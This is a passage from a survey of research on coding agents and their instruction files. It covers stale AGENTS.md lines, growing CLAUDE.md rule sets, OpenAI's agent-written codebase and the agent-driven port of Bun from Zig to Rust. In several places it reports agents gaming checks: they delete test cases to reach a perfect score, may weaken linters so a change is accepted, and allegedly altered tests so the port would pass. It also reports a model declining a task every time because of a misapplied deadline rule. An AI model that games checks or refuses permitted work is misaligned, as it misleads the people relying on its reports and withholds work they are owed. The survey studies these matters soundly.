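In *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026), Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues at ETH Zurich tested the remedy. They built a benchmark, CTXBENCH, with 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had written a context file. Agents tried each task without a context file, with the developers' file, and with a file that the agent's own model had generated using the harness's recommended command. The researchers also used 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, but could test only generated files there because those projects have no context files of their own. Sonnet 4.5 ran in Claude Code, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 mini ran in Codex, and Qwen3-30B-Coder ran in Qwen Code.

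The table compares each kind of file with no file, averaged over the four models. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the file had no effect on success.

| Context file | Benchmark | Change in success | p-value | Change in cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written by developers | CTXBENCH | +2.4% | 0.21 | about +19% |
| Written by a model | CTXBENCH | −2% | 0.37 | +23% |
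| Written by a model | SWE-bench Lite | −0.5% | 0.87 | +20% |

None of the changes in success is distinguishable from chance. Developers' files did better than generated ones in a direct comparison (p = 0.038), but this is modest evidence because it was one of four comparisons.

Agents did act on the files. They used the package tool uv 1.6 times per task when the context file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. With a context file they also ran more tests, searched more and read more files, which explains the higher cost. Many context files contained an overview of the repository, but agents with an overview did not reach the relevant code sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues advise against generated files for now. They recommend that developers' files contain only what an agent needs and cannot find in the project's README, such as an unusual convention.

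However, the experiment is a weak test of whether an instruction file helps an agent that lacks context. The researchers had a model rewrite every task description to specify the expected behaviour precisely, so agents rarely lacked a fact they needed. In the online shop, by contrast, neither the request nor the code revealed the false errors. The tests also did not measure whether agents' code followed the project's conventions, and getting agents to follow them is one of the main reasons for having an instruction file.

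A smaller study, *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026), found a similar result for success rates. Khatri ran Claude Code and Codex on 17 tasks from three projects, for 288 scored runs. Claude Code's pass rate was 53.3% without the context file and 55.6% with it, while Codex's was 58.8% without it and 56.9% with it. In the near misses, Khatri found that the agents had more often lacked skill than knowledge. In one task, the agent should have renewed a login token before it expired, but it wrote code that retried after a failure. With so few tasks, the study had only a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point effect.

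One project's context file did seem to save time. It contained a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes, which an agent would otherwise have to learn by waiting. With the warning, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7 and finished about 23% sooner, though the comparison covers only five tasks.

Studies conflict on how instruction files affect the cost of running an agent. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) found that agents with an AGENTS.md file finished 20% faster on average and produced 20% fewer output tokens. Gloaguen and colleagues used other tasks and measured the total cost, including the text the model reads. A file with good commands may save work on some tasks and prompt unnecessary checks on others, so neither result is likely to hold for every project.

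Single-task benchmarks also cannot show whether a context file protects the code over many months. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) found that among projects that had adopted agents, quality declined almost only in those that had committed no configuration for them. But as the paper acknowledges, teams that write down their rules are probably more disciplined in other ways too.

### Lines that are no longer true

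*Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) found references to missing code in the context files of 23% of 356 repositories. In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, Ghimire and Damian (2026) checked 41,090 individual mentions of files and folders in 3,346 projects and estimate that only 2.2% were wrong, compared with 3.5% in READMEs. When a code change made a mention outdated, developers fixed it in 61% of cases, mostly in the same commit.

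The two results are compatible because the first counts repositories and the second counts individual mentions. The projects in the second study had about 12 mentions each. If each mention has a 2.2% chance of being wrong, the chance that a project has at least one wrong mention is

1 − 0.978¹² ≈ 0.23

or 23%. The studies looked at different kinds of reference, so the close match is partly luck, but a low error rate per line can clearly leave many projects with an error somewhere.

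Rules about which parts of a program may use which others were less accurate. Ghimire and Damian checked 184 of these rules and found that 33 (18%) were already broken on the day they were written, usually by older code. Such a rule often describes a structure the team wants but has not yet built.

*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) tested what agents do when the instruction file conflicts with the code. In each of 40 small projects, all the existing code followed one convention and the instruction file prescribed another, such as using `print` instead of logging. Claude Code and Codex followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and in 17 of those the project's original tests then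 failed.

Xu and Wu attribute this to the harness, which presents the context file to the model as an instruction and the code as tool output. Developers train models to prioritize instructions over tool output so that text hidden in a web page cannot take control of an agent. When Xu and Wu added one sentence to the user's own instruction file giving existing code precedence over documentation, the share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%.

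The sentence works well when the file is outdated, as it was in every project in the experiment. It could do harm when the file is right and the code is wrong. An agent that gives precedence to existing code would copy the rule violations that Ghimire and Damian found.

An outdated line can also waste effort without affecting the result. Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, took three outdated lines from open-source projects and had agents fix bugs with each line left as it was, corrected or removed. One line, from the pyflow project, was a command for running tests in a folder that had since moved. Agents used the old folder in 78 of 80 runs. The command found no tests, but the agents had shortened its output with a second command that succeeded, so Claude Code did not flag an error. As a result, the first check of the finished fix tested nothing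 in 19 of Sonnet 5.5's 40 runs.

The agents noticed that the test command was outdated soon enough to fix nearly every bug, and they were equally successful whether the command was outdated, corrected or removed. Sonnet 5.5 needed about 7.8 tool calls with the outdated command and 5.8 with the corrected one. Removing the command didn't help, because the agent then had to work out how to run the tests. Another outdated line, which gave the location of some code, had no effect in 84 runs because no task required that code.

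None of the 732 runs ended with a corrected context file. This is understandable, since the task was to fix a bug, but it means that the next session starts with the same wrong line. An outdated line can therefore waste a little effort in every session without ever causing a task to fail.

### One developer's ledger of failures

A rule can also become unnecessary because the model has changed. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, studied this in a personal repository that three agent tools edited daily. It held text documents and small scripts for job applications, language study and deadlines. When an agent made a mistake that might recur, the developer's policy was to add a written rule or an automatic check and log the reason.

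Hassanzadeh Aliabadi listed 118 failures found in six weeks of commits, logs, audit reports and diary entries. Two language models classified the failures independently, and the developer settled their disagreements. The fix was a new or edited written rule in 23 cases, code such as a check or script in 38, and a correction to the affected document in 57.

The largest class, with 48 failures (40.7%), was drift, where documents no longer matched the files. For example, adding a new set of instructions for one kind of task made the total given in another document wrong. Each new automatic check stopped one kind of drift, but a different kind appeared within one to nine days.

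Drift's 40.7% share depends heavily on when the developer looked, since 35 of the 48 cases came from two audits on a single day. Without those 35, drift would make up only 13 of 83 failures, and false statements by agents would be the largest class with 20. Drift may well be common, but it goes unnoticed until somebody looks for it.

A language model audited the documents every month. To measure how many outdated statements the audits missed, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi ran the audit on an old version of the repository that had 47 known ones. On average, a single audit found 49.6% of them with Claude Sonnet 5.5, 41.1% with Opus 5.5, and 26.2% with Haiku 5.5. At least 93% of the findings in each run were correct.

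The three Sonnet audits together found 63.8% of the 47 statements. They would have found 87.5% if each had found a random half, but they tended to miss the same ones. The models' true detection rates may be lower, since 22 of the statements were on the list only because an earlier audit by a model had found them. The models did better on 20 errors that the developer had planted for the test, and Sonnet found 80% of them. A team that tests its audit with planted errors may overestimate how well the audit works.

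### Testing old rules on newer models

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, a developer, replayed five past failures to see which safeguards were still necessary. Each replay used two copies of the repository, one from just before the fix and one with only that fix added. Sonnet 5.5 was given the original task three times on each copy.

| Past failure | Safeguard | Failures without it | Failures with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
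| Leaving an old count in a document | Automatic check | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Quoting a decision that a later log entry had reversed | Written rule | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Using an em dash in a cover letter | Automatic check | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Wiping unsaved notes with a Git command | Automatic block | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Estimating at least twice the real running time | Written rule | No result | No result |

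The check on counts was clearly still useful. When it rejected a commit and listed the wrong lines, the agent corrected them.

Only the rule about reversed decisions looks unnecessary. The cover-letter test is inconclusive because both copies contained a written ban on em dashes, which may have been enough. In the Git test, the agent never tried the dangerous command, so the block was never tested. A safeguard against a rare but serious mistake may be worth keeping even if the mistake does not occur in six runs.

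The test of the rule on time estimates produced no result for Sonnet 5.5, which declined the task every time. It declined because the agents also had instructions to postpone unimportant work when a deadline was near, and the old deadlines in the copies looked close by the computer's current clock. The older Sonnet 4.5 did attempt the task, but it overestimated in two of three runs with the rule and in two of three without it, so the rule on time estimates may never have worked.

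The rule about reversed decisions shows what a rule's life could look like:

1. **Incident.** An agent quoted a decision from the repository's log, although a newer entry had reversed it.
2. **Rule.** The developer added an instruction to check the newest log entry first.
3. **New model.** Sonnet 5.5 became available, and the rule stayed in place.
4. **Re-test.** Asked about the reversed decision, Sonnet 5.5 read the newest entry first in all six runs, three of them without the rule.
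5. **Removal.** The rule is now a candidate for the archive. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi proposes retiring such rules but does not report having removed this one.

Three successes are too few to justify removal. A model that quotes the wrong entry 30% of the time would still pass three runs in a row 34% of the time (0.7³). Catching a 10% failure rate takes 29 runs, as calculated in the previous section. That would be affordable here, since the 30 main replays cost about $3.55 in total.

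The test also lacks a control. The original incidents involved Claude Opus models and Google's Antigravity tool, and the developer did not replay this failure on an older model. If the old model also passed the replay, the reconstructed task would be too easy to show a change in model behaviour. A re-test is convincing only if, without the rule, the old model fails and the new one succeeds. The team has to run this control before the old model's shutdown date.

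The study has the usual weaknesses of research by one person on their own project. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi wrote most of the fixes, chose the replays and approved the answer key for the audit. The repository holds mainly personal documents, so its share of drift may be higher than a software project's. Six weeks was too short to tell whether most fixes worked, and the outcome was unknown for 71 of the 118 failures.

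### Why obsolete rules stay

When an agent avoids a mistake, normal use doesn't show whether the rule against it is working or unnecessary. A missing rule is easier to notice because something goes wrong. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) cites Anthropic's advice on updating CLAUDE.md, which is similarly uneven. Anthropic advises users to add to the file when Claude makes the same mistake twice, but for removing old lines it advises only reviewing the file periodically.

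Rules therefore pile up. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, followed 247,694 instructions in 1,867 repositories and found that the number of instructions in a file grew by 226% on average over its lifetime. The older an instruction was, the less likely anyone was to delete it. Chakrabarti explains this with a simple model:

h(a) ≈ ρ(a) × s(a)

Here a is an instruction's age in commits, h(a) is the chance that someone deletes it at that age, ρ(a) is the chance that the reason for it is still recoverable, and s(a) is the chance that it is unnecessary. If reasons are lost at a constant rate, ρ(a) = e^(−ba). The best fit to the data is b = 0.222, so ρ(a) halves about every three commits and is down to 11% after ten. After that, hardly anyone dares to delete the instruction. Under this model, 74.5% of instructions stay until somebody rewrites the whole file, so a team that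 adds four with every commit would keep about three of them.

The data show only the deletions, and forgetting is an inference from their pattern. Chakrabarti tested some alternative explanations, such as that bad instructions disappear early and good ones remain, but they fitted the data less well.

Testing one instruction at a time does not fully solve the problem either, because two instructions may prevent the same mistake. Removing either one then does no harm, but removing both does. The median file has 39 instructions, so testing every combination would take 2³⁹, or about 550 billion, tests. Knowing why someone added an instruction makes this search unnecessary.

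The usual remedy is to rewrite the whole file. In 11 cases that Chakrabarti examined, rewrites cut the average number of instructions from 111 to 27. Agents then met only 37.5% of the project's requirements, down from 42.1%, evidently because some of the deleted instructions had been useful.

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi proposes that each rule record the model version that made it necessary and a date for a re-test. For the rule about reversed decisions, an entry might look like this:

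```
Rule:     Check the newest log entry before quoting a decision.
Reason:   An agent quoted a decision that a later entry had reversed.
Model:    name and version of the model that made the mistake
Re-test:  at the next model upgrade, or after three months
Test:     ask about the reversed decision, without this rule
```

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) independently suggests a similar approach, in which each lesson has an owner, supporting evidence and a test. The paper also draws a warning from expert systems, which were programs that applied rules written by specialists. Their rules became inconsistent and expensive to maintain, and agents can now propose new rules faster than people can check them. No study has yet compared a project that re-tests its rules in this way with one that doesn't.

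### Reasons and commands

Most lines in context files are commands without reasons. Chakrabarti found a reason recorded for only 0.9% of instructions. For the online shop, a command might be "Do not remove the fifteen-minute check." The command would protect the check, but it would stay in the file after the warehouse had repaired its system, because nobody would know it was no longer needed. The check exists because the warehouse sometimes accepts an order but replies with an error. If the file included that reason, a later agent could ask whether the errors still occur and see that code for returned goods might need the same protection.

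Chakrabarti tested whether recording the reasons for instructions helps a model maintain an instruction file. In a simulation with short writing tasks, files without recorded reasons grew to about three times the necessary size over 51 rounds of edits, while files with reasons ended up only 1.4% too large. Agents met the same share of requirements with both. In the 11 real cases, a model given reasons reconstructed from the project's history cut the files to an average of 92 instructions, and agents then met 44.2% of the requirements. Without the reasons, the model removed fewer instructions and agents met 37.6%. This is the best available evidence for recording reasons, but it is about maintaining instructions, not changing code.

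Software teams had formats for recording reasons long before coding agents existed. An architecture decision record is a short document about one important decision. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) lists its parts as the context, the decision, its consequences and a status such as accepted or superseded. Teams keep superseded records so that later readers can see what they tried before. The status has to be correct and easy to see, because an agent may find the old record and miss the new one, the same mistake that led to the rule about reversed decisions.

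Decision records usually cover large choices, such as which database to use. Stetsenko (2026), in *Lore*, proposes recording smaller ones in commit messages, using labelled lines that Git can already search. In the online shop, the first agent wrote only "Fix order sync". In Stetsenko's format, the message could have been:

```
Stop double parcels after a false error from the warehouse

Constraint: Warehouse may accept an order but reply with an error
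Rejected: Ask whether the order arrived | answer lags by ten minutes
Directive: Keep this check even though order numbers are unique
Not-tested: False errors, which the stand-in warehouse never sends
```

Such a commit message would have preserved both the reason for the check and the rejected idea. Stetsenko argues that this kind of record cannot drift, since Git stores it with the change it describes. The message will always describe that change accurately, but the constraint it records can become false if the warehouse repairs its system. Correcting the message would then mean rewriting the project's history, so a later commit has to record the new situation. An agent also has to look up the message before it edits the code, whereas the harness loads a context file automatically.

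*Why Git Is the Memory Solution for the Agentic Development Lifecycle* describes a way to save the reasons for code changes without anyone writing them up. In its example, an engineer interrupts an agent to explain why a program should not retry failed deliveries at fixed intervals. The system stores the session with a link to the resulting commit, so a later agent can retrieve the explanation when someone asks about the retry rule.

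Experiments show that agents follow commands, often even outdated ones. There is no comparable evidence that decision records or structured commit messages stop an agent from damaging code. Stetsenko suggests giving two teams the same project for six months and counting how often agents propose ideas their team has already rejected, but has not yet run the study. A smaller experiment would extend the first section's test for missing context by putting the reason for the shop's check in a context file, a decision record, the commit message or nowhere, and counting how often agents keep the check.

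## A product codebase written by agents at OpenAI

A written rule helps only if the agent reads and follows it. One team at OpenAI had Codex agents write all of a product's code, and turned many of its rules into automatic checks. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes the project's first five months.

All the figures come from OpenAI. The repository was empty in late August 2025 and held about a million lines by February 2026, including documentation, infrastructure and internal tools. Three engineers, later seven, directed the agents and merged roughly 1,500 pull requests, but wrote no code themselves. The product was an internal beta with hundreds of users at OpenAI and some outside testers. Lopopolo estimates the work took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand.

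In Latent Space's *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*, a podcast interview from April 2026, Lopopolo lists five versions of the model behind the agents, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. New models, as well as new sessions, therefore had to continue code that earlier agents had written.

### A short file that points to longer ones

The team first put all its guidance for agents into one large AGENTS.md. The file took up context that the agents needed for the task and the code, people stopped maintaining it, and agents could not tell which rules were still true. The team replaced it with a table of contents of about 100 lines for a `docs` folder, which holds design decisions, product specifications, plans, and separate documents on topics such as security and reliability. An agent starts with the short file and opens the documents it needs for its task.

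This is a remedy for missing context. In the online shop, AGENTS.md might point to a reliability document that explains the warehouse's false errors. An agent asked to simplify the order code would learn why the fifteen-minute check exists if it followed the pointer. In the experiments in the previous section, context files had little effect on success, but few of the tasks depended on a fact like this one.

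Agents cannot see what is in a chat thread or a person's head, so Lopopolo's team keeps moving such knowledge into the repository. In one case, a network request without a time limit set off an alert. Lopopolo had Codex add the limit and write a rule in the reliability document that all network calls must have one. In a London talk, *Harness Engineering* (2026), he also recommends an automatic check that every web request has a time limit and a retry. Such a check would have caught the Devin commit that Liu and colleagues found, in which a web request could wait forever.

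In the online shop, however, the retry half of that rule could do damage, because resending an order after a false error caused the double parcels. One of Latent Space's interviewers raised the concern that a rule made permanent after one incident may have exceptions nobody thought of. Lopopolo replied that the prompts allow agents to push back. But an agent can only object to the retry if it knows about the false errors.

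### Plans stored with the code

An agent works from a short temporary plan for a small change. For complex work, it writes a longer plan with a log of progress and decisions. The team stores these longer plans in the repository and keeps them there after completion, next to a list of known technical debt.

Like the handoff notes in KC and Budathoki's experiment, these plans address missing context. A decision log can also record an option that an agent tried and rejected. The reason for the shop's check might still have been lost, because the fix was small and the agent could well have used a temporary plan.

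### A dependency that a program can reject

The product is a desktop application. At first, all its code was in a single package, so the team could not stop one part from calling the internal functions of another. Lopopolo says this ended in "a mess". The team then split the code into about 750 packages and set rules for which parts may use which.

Within each business area, such as the application's settings, the code has six layers:

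Types → Config → Repo → Service → Runtime → UI

Code may depend only "forward" along this chain, which presumably means that a later layer may use an earlier one but not the reverse. Functions that many areas need, such as login, enter through a single interface. Linters and structural tests enforce these rules. Linters use static analysis to look for forbidden patterns, and structural tests examine how the files fit together.

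With the layers numbered from 1 to 6, the check only has to look at each import, a line through which one file uses code from another:

Allowed if: layer of the importing file ≥ layer of the imported file

Suppose an agent is working on the online shop's code for sending orders, which belongs to the Service layer. It needs the list of possible order statuses, finds one in the UI layer's code for the order page, and imports it. The program works, but someone who later redesigns the page and renames a status could stop orders from going out.

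The check knows nothing about this danger. It finds a layer 4 file that imports from layer 6 and rejects the change. OpenAI's team writes its error messages as instructions to the agent, so this one might be:

```
orders/service/send.ts imports OrderStatus from orders/ui/status.ts.
Service code must not depend on UI code.
Move OrderStatus to orders/types and import it from there in both files.
```

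The agent moves the list, changes both files and runs the check again. Neither this agent nor any later one has to know why the rule exists.

The check addresses two of the causes of decline. Its message gives the agent a missing fact when the agent needs it, and the rejection keeps a defect out of the code that later agents inherit. The check also gives some protection when model behaviour changes, because it still applies if a new model ignores a convention the old one followed. A written rule is less effective. Ghimire and Damian found that existing code often broke such rules the day they were written, and an automatic check would have listed those violations on its first run.

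An agent can satisfy a check without solving the problem. In the example, it could paste a copy of the list into the sending code, and the two copies could later differ. The team has a separate check for duplicate definitions of data formats, and others for naming and file length. Agents also write the checks, so an agent could in principle weaken one to get its change accepted. Lopopolo's post describes no protection against this. The worry is realistic because the agents in Huang and colleagues' compiler project removed test cases while working towards a perfect score.

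Rules about layers would not have caught the deletion of the shop's fifteen-minute check, because removing the check adds no import. Catching the deletion requires a test of what the code does.

### Agents that correct the documents

Automatic checks also confirm that the documents have the right structure and link to one another. A recurring "doc-gardening" agent looks for statements that no longer match the code and opens pull requests to correct them. Lopopolo told Latent Space that agents also go through the stored logs of the whole team's Codex sessions every day to find ways to improve the team's work, and that the team puts the lessons back into the repository.

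Both routines address missing context, and the first also removes false context. Lopopolo doesn't report how many outdated statements the gardening agent finds. In Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's test, a single audit by the best model found only about half of the outdated statements.

Correcting documents to match the code is risky when the code is wrong. If an agent had deleted the shop's check, a document describing the check would look outdated. The gardening agent might then delete that description, which would be the last record of the requirement.

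### When agents copy bad code

Agents imitate the code they find. Lopopolo acknowledges that Codex also copies "uneven or suboptimal" patterns and that the codebase drifts as a result. Pan and colleagues saw a small example of such copying when an agent reused the faulty `splitlines()` call from its own earlier helper.

For a time, OpenAI's engineers spent every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop". They also looked for ways to stop each kind of fault from coming back. As the number of changes grew, cleaning up by hand took too much time, so the team wrote "golden principles", rules specific enough for an agent to apply. One is to use shared helper functions instead of writing new ones. Another is to check the form of incoming data instead of guessing it.

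Codex tasks now scan the code regularly for violations, update a quality grade for each part of the product, and open small pull requests with repairs. Lopopolo writes that most of these take less than a minute to review and can be merged automatically. Tessl's *OpenAI's Framework for Shipping Code at 70 PRs/Week* (2026), a write-up of a later interview, reports that a person approves or rejects the proposals and that the next scan takes those decisions into account.

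The clean-up addresses inherited defects. Lopopolo argues that technical debt is best repaid continuously in small amounts, and a simple calculation supports this. If the copies of a bad pattern multiply by g between two clean-ups, and each clean-up removes a share c of them, then

New number of copies = old number × g × (1 − c)

If the number of copies grows by 20% and the clean-up then removes 30% of them, there are 16% fewer than before (1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84). If the team waits until the number has doubled, the same clean-up leaves 40% more than before (2 × 0.7 = 1.4). When no principle covers a bad pattern, the clean-up removes none of its copies (c = 0), and the pattern keeps spreading until somebody recognises it.

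A clean-up can also break things, as the simplification in the online shop did. A person who spent less than a minute on that pull request would have seen only that the code was shorter and the tests passed.

### What people still check

A million lines in 1,500 pull requests is about 670 lines per request. Lopopolo gives an average of 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day, so an engineer reviewing that many would have to read more than 2,300 new lines daily. The team made human review optional and gave most of the reviewing to other agents, some of which check only security or reliability.

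At first, the writing agent accepted every review comment, and some reviews repeated without making progress. The team then told the reviewing agents to favour merging and allowed the writing agent to postpone or reject comments. People mostly read samples of the code after it has merged. A person must also approve a basic test of the application before each release.

Lopopolo defends the loose merging rules by saying that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive." This is true only of faults that somebody notices, and agents in Wang and colleagues' experiment rarely noticed the errors they inherited. *How OpenAI Engineers use Codex to Tackle Big Projects with Rigor* (Nicholson, 2025) describes a stricter standard among other OpenAI engineers, who keep humans "fully accountable for every line that ships", although a person can be accountable for code without having read it.

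The engineers also know less about their own product. Lopopolo told Latent Space that he had often lost track of the state of the code. When the team replaced the tool Codex uses to operate the application, he didn't find out for about three weeks, because Codex kept working as before. The team meets for 45 minutes every day to share what has changed, trying to maintain what Naur would call a theory of a program, though none of them wrote it.

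### Two model upgrades

The team began using GPT-5.2 after its winter holiday. Lopopolo says that pull requests per engineer then rose from about 3.5 a day to between 5 and 10, without any other work on the repository. If so, the safeguards don't explain the increase, although they may have helped the team cope with it.

GPT-5.3 caused trouble because Codex could now run commands in the background and the new model was less likely to wait for slow ones. Over about a week, the team rebuilt the system that turns the source code into a working application, until a build took less than a minute. The episode shows that a repository can suit one combination of model and harness and need rebuilding for the next. It doesn't show what the model alone would have done, because the harness changed at the same time.

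Lopopolo expects tests and linters to remain useful as models improve, because running them is part of writing reliable software anyway. He is more sceptical of separate software that restricts what the agent can do. His colleagues Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock (2026) describe an example in *Open-source spec para sa Codex orchestration*. The first versions of Symphony, a system that gives each open task to an agent, only let Codex write the code for a task. The team later dropped this limit because the models could also open several pull requests and respond to reviews.

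### How much the account shows

Even the figures for output are inconsistent. Tessl reports a rise from 3.5 to 70 pull requests per engineer per week between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. The 3.5 is probably a daily figure, since even seven engineers at 3.5 a week would have merged only about 540 pull requests in five months. In that case, the increase would be fourfold rather than twentyfold, assuming a five-day working week.

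Output is weak evidence of quality. Lopopolo's post gives no rates of defects, reverts or follow-up fixes, and outsiders cannot measure them because the repository is private. It also has no comparison group, such as a team that used the same models without the safeguards. The models improved while the team was adding its checks, so if the number of faults had fallen, it would be unclear which change was responsible. OpenAI could test the layer rule by giving one model the same series of tasks on two copies of the repository, with the check switched off in one.

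The conditions were also unusually favourable. Lopopolo had previously led developer productivity for 350 engineers at the financial technology company Brex. The team could use OpenAI's models without limit. Lopopolo used roughly a billion tokens a day, which Latent Space estimates would cost $2,000 to $3,000 a day at market prices. The engineers also started with an empty repository, so they could design it around the agents. Lopopolo warns against assuming that the results will carry over to other projects.

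In *Harness Engineering*, Böckeler (2026), of the software consultancy Thoughtworks, found the approach promising but noted that OpenAI has a vested interest in people believing that AI can maintain code. Her main objection is that the safeguards all concern the code's internal quality, and that OpenAI's post lacks "verification of functionality and behaviour".

In Lopopolo's account, agents write tests, start the application, reproduce a bug, and record videos of the failure and of the repaired version. Unlike a video, which shows only that the program worked when it was recorded, a stored test can be run again after every later change. The post gives no detail on how well the tests cover the product's behaviour. Kotliarskyi and colleagues, who worked on the same repository, later wrote that agents sometimes got things quite wrong, so the team added tests that exercise the whole application.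 Engineers still handle ambiguous problems directly.

Böckeler also doubts that the method suits older codebases. Adding such checks to a project that never had them may produce more alerts than anyone can handle, and the repairs may not be worth the effort. In her later article, *Harness engineering for coding agent users*, she writes more generally that such safeguards should make the agent more likely to get a change right the first time, and should correct as many of the remaining faults as possible before a person sees them.

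Lopopolo told Latent Space that readers had given his post to their own agents and instructed them to reorganise a repository in the same way, and that this was "wildly effective". This anecdote does not replicate his result, because nobody measured the code before and after.

Lopopolo writes that OpenAI doesn't yet know whether the structure of a codebase written entirely by agents will stay coherent over years. The first five months could not show what happens when the people who understand the design leave, because Lopopolo, who started the project, was still there.

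## Tests and proofs that outlast the author of the code

A test can preserve a requirement after everyone who knew the reason for it has left. If the online shop's tests had covered the case where a warehouse accepts an order but replies with an error, the agent that deleted the fifteen-minute check would have seen a test fail. In May 2026, agents replaced most of the code of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and the project relied on its existing tests to check whether the new code behaved like the old code.

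### A port checked with the old tests

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and builds Claude Code on it, so he has an interest in the project's success.

The team wanted to get rid of recurring memory bugs. In Zig, programmers have to write the code that releases memory wherever it is needed. If they forget, the program leaks memory, and if they release the same memory twice, it can crash. Rust releases most memory automatically, and its compiler rejects many of the remaining mistakes. Sumner estimates that the translation would have taken three engineers who knew the code about a year. He did it in 11 days with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, running about 64 agents at a time, for around $165,000 at API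 prices.

The new code was supposed to keep the old code's behavior and structure. Bun's tests are written in TypeScript and run against the finished program, so the same tests could check both versions. If the tests had been in Zig, the agents would have had to translate them too, and could have made the same mistake in a test and in the code it checked.

| Platform | Assertions | Tests | Test files |
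| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Debian Linux | 1,386,826 | 60,624 | 4,174 |
| macOS | 1,259,953 | 58,850 | 4,175 |
| Windows | 1,007,544 | 57,337 | 4,173 |

An assertion compares one actual result with the expected one. The suite includes tests of single functions, tests for memory leaks, and runs of whole web applications.

Before the translation, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. Agents also recorded how long each stored value has to stay in memory, which Zig code often leaves unstated. The two documents gave each agent context it would not have had on its own. After a trial on three files, one agent translated each file, two others looked for errors, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers worked in separate sessions and were told to assume the code was wrong. One of them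 noticed that the new code, which had compiled without errors, released a connection's memory immediately even though a library was not due to close the connection until later.

The code would not compile at first, so agents worked through about 16,000 compiler errors before turning to the failing tests. Two days after the first run on the project's test servers, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new code on 14 May, when every test passed on all six platforms. He reports that the agents did not skip or delete any tests, and that he checked by hand that the tests were really running.

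According to the Dutch trade site Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust*, unnamed critics say that some tests were changed so that the Rust version would pass. This doesn't contradict Sumner, since a changed test is neither skipped nor deleted. Some changes may also have been justified. One test gave Bun a configuration file with 25,000 nested levels and expected an error. The Rust version failed this test because it needed less memory per level than the old version and could read the file.

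### What the tests missed

By July, users and developers had found 19 regressions from the port, and the team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but means something different. Suppose the online shop's program records each order number it has sent, and checks in the same line that the number is new:

```rust
debug_assert!(sent_orders.insert(order_number));
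```

In Zig, the equivalent line always runs. Rust's `debug_assert!` is only for debugging, so the compiler leaves out everything inside the brackets when it builds the version for users. The program would work on a developer's machine but never record an order in real use. In Bun, a line like this kept a list of changed files up to date. Without it, some React projects failed with an error when a developer edited a file.

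Another regression came from a placeholder. An agent had set a block size to 64 instead of 2,048 and left a comment that a later phase would supply the right value, but none did. This cut the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, a limit that some real projects exceeded. The smaller block size also exposed an off-by-one error that the agents had copied from the Zig code.

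The first stable version in Rust, *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 August. Two weeks later, the release notes for the next version, *Bun v1.4.1* (Jarred, 2026), marked 15 of the repaired faults as regressions in 1.4.0. For example, web requests with a time limit of four seconds or less timed out too early, and a command for deleting folders failed. The notes don't show how many of the 15 came from the port, and some may have come from the many features that 1.4 also added. *Bun v1.4.2* (Dylan, 2026), released a day after 1.4.1, repairs a fault that 1.4.1 had introduced.

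The port also removed faults. Sumner counts 128 bugs in the last Zig version that do not occur in the Rust version. In one test that bundled the same project 2,000 times, memory use fell from 6,745 to 609 megabytes. Claude Code has used the Rust version since 17 June, and Sumner writes that hardly anyone noticed the switch. Willison (2026) confirmed the switch in July by finding the names of 563 Rust source files inside the installed program.

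Kelley (2026), who created Zig and had long been critical of Bun's code, asks in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* why a test suite that missed so many bugs in the old code should be good enough to catch those in the new code. All 19 regressions got past the tests, which supports his objection. But the tests needed to show less in the port than in ordinary development. They only had to show that behaviour had not changed, and an old bug that survives a translation is not a new loss. Kelley also disputes Sumner's statement that the team was already fuzzing the Zig version (running it on large numbers of generated inputs). He says the team told him it wasn't fuzzing anything.

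Bun is strong evidence that tests can make up for much of what agents don't remember, but it is weaker evidence for projects whose authors have left. Bun's agents could look up the right behaviour in the old code, and the engineer who supervised them had written the first version himself. An agent adding a new feature has no older program to compare it with.

### The same symbol with a new meaning

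Misleading similarity between old and new code also caused most of the failures in an experiment reported in *Articulate but Wrong* (Reddy, Lolla and Sanku, 2026). Eleven models converted 60 short functions from Python 2 to Python 3. Twenty were traps, which can run in Python 3 but give different results unless the model changes them correctly. Another 20 were controls that needed no change. The remaining 20 used features that Python 3 has removed or renamed, so a careless conversion usually fails visibly.

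One kind of trap is division:

```python
def solve(a, b):
    return a / b
```

Suppose `solve(a, b)` returns `a / b`. In Python 2, `solve(5, 2)` returns 2, because dividing one whole number by another drops the remainder. In Python 3, the same call returns 2.5. To keep the old result, a model has to write `a // b`. In a real project, that may still be wrong if some callers pass decimal numbers, because `5.0 / 2` gives 2.5 in Python 2, while `5.0 // 2` gives 2.0. The right conversion depends on how the rest of the program uses the function.

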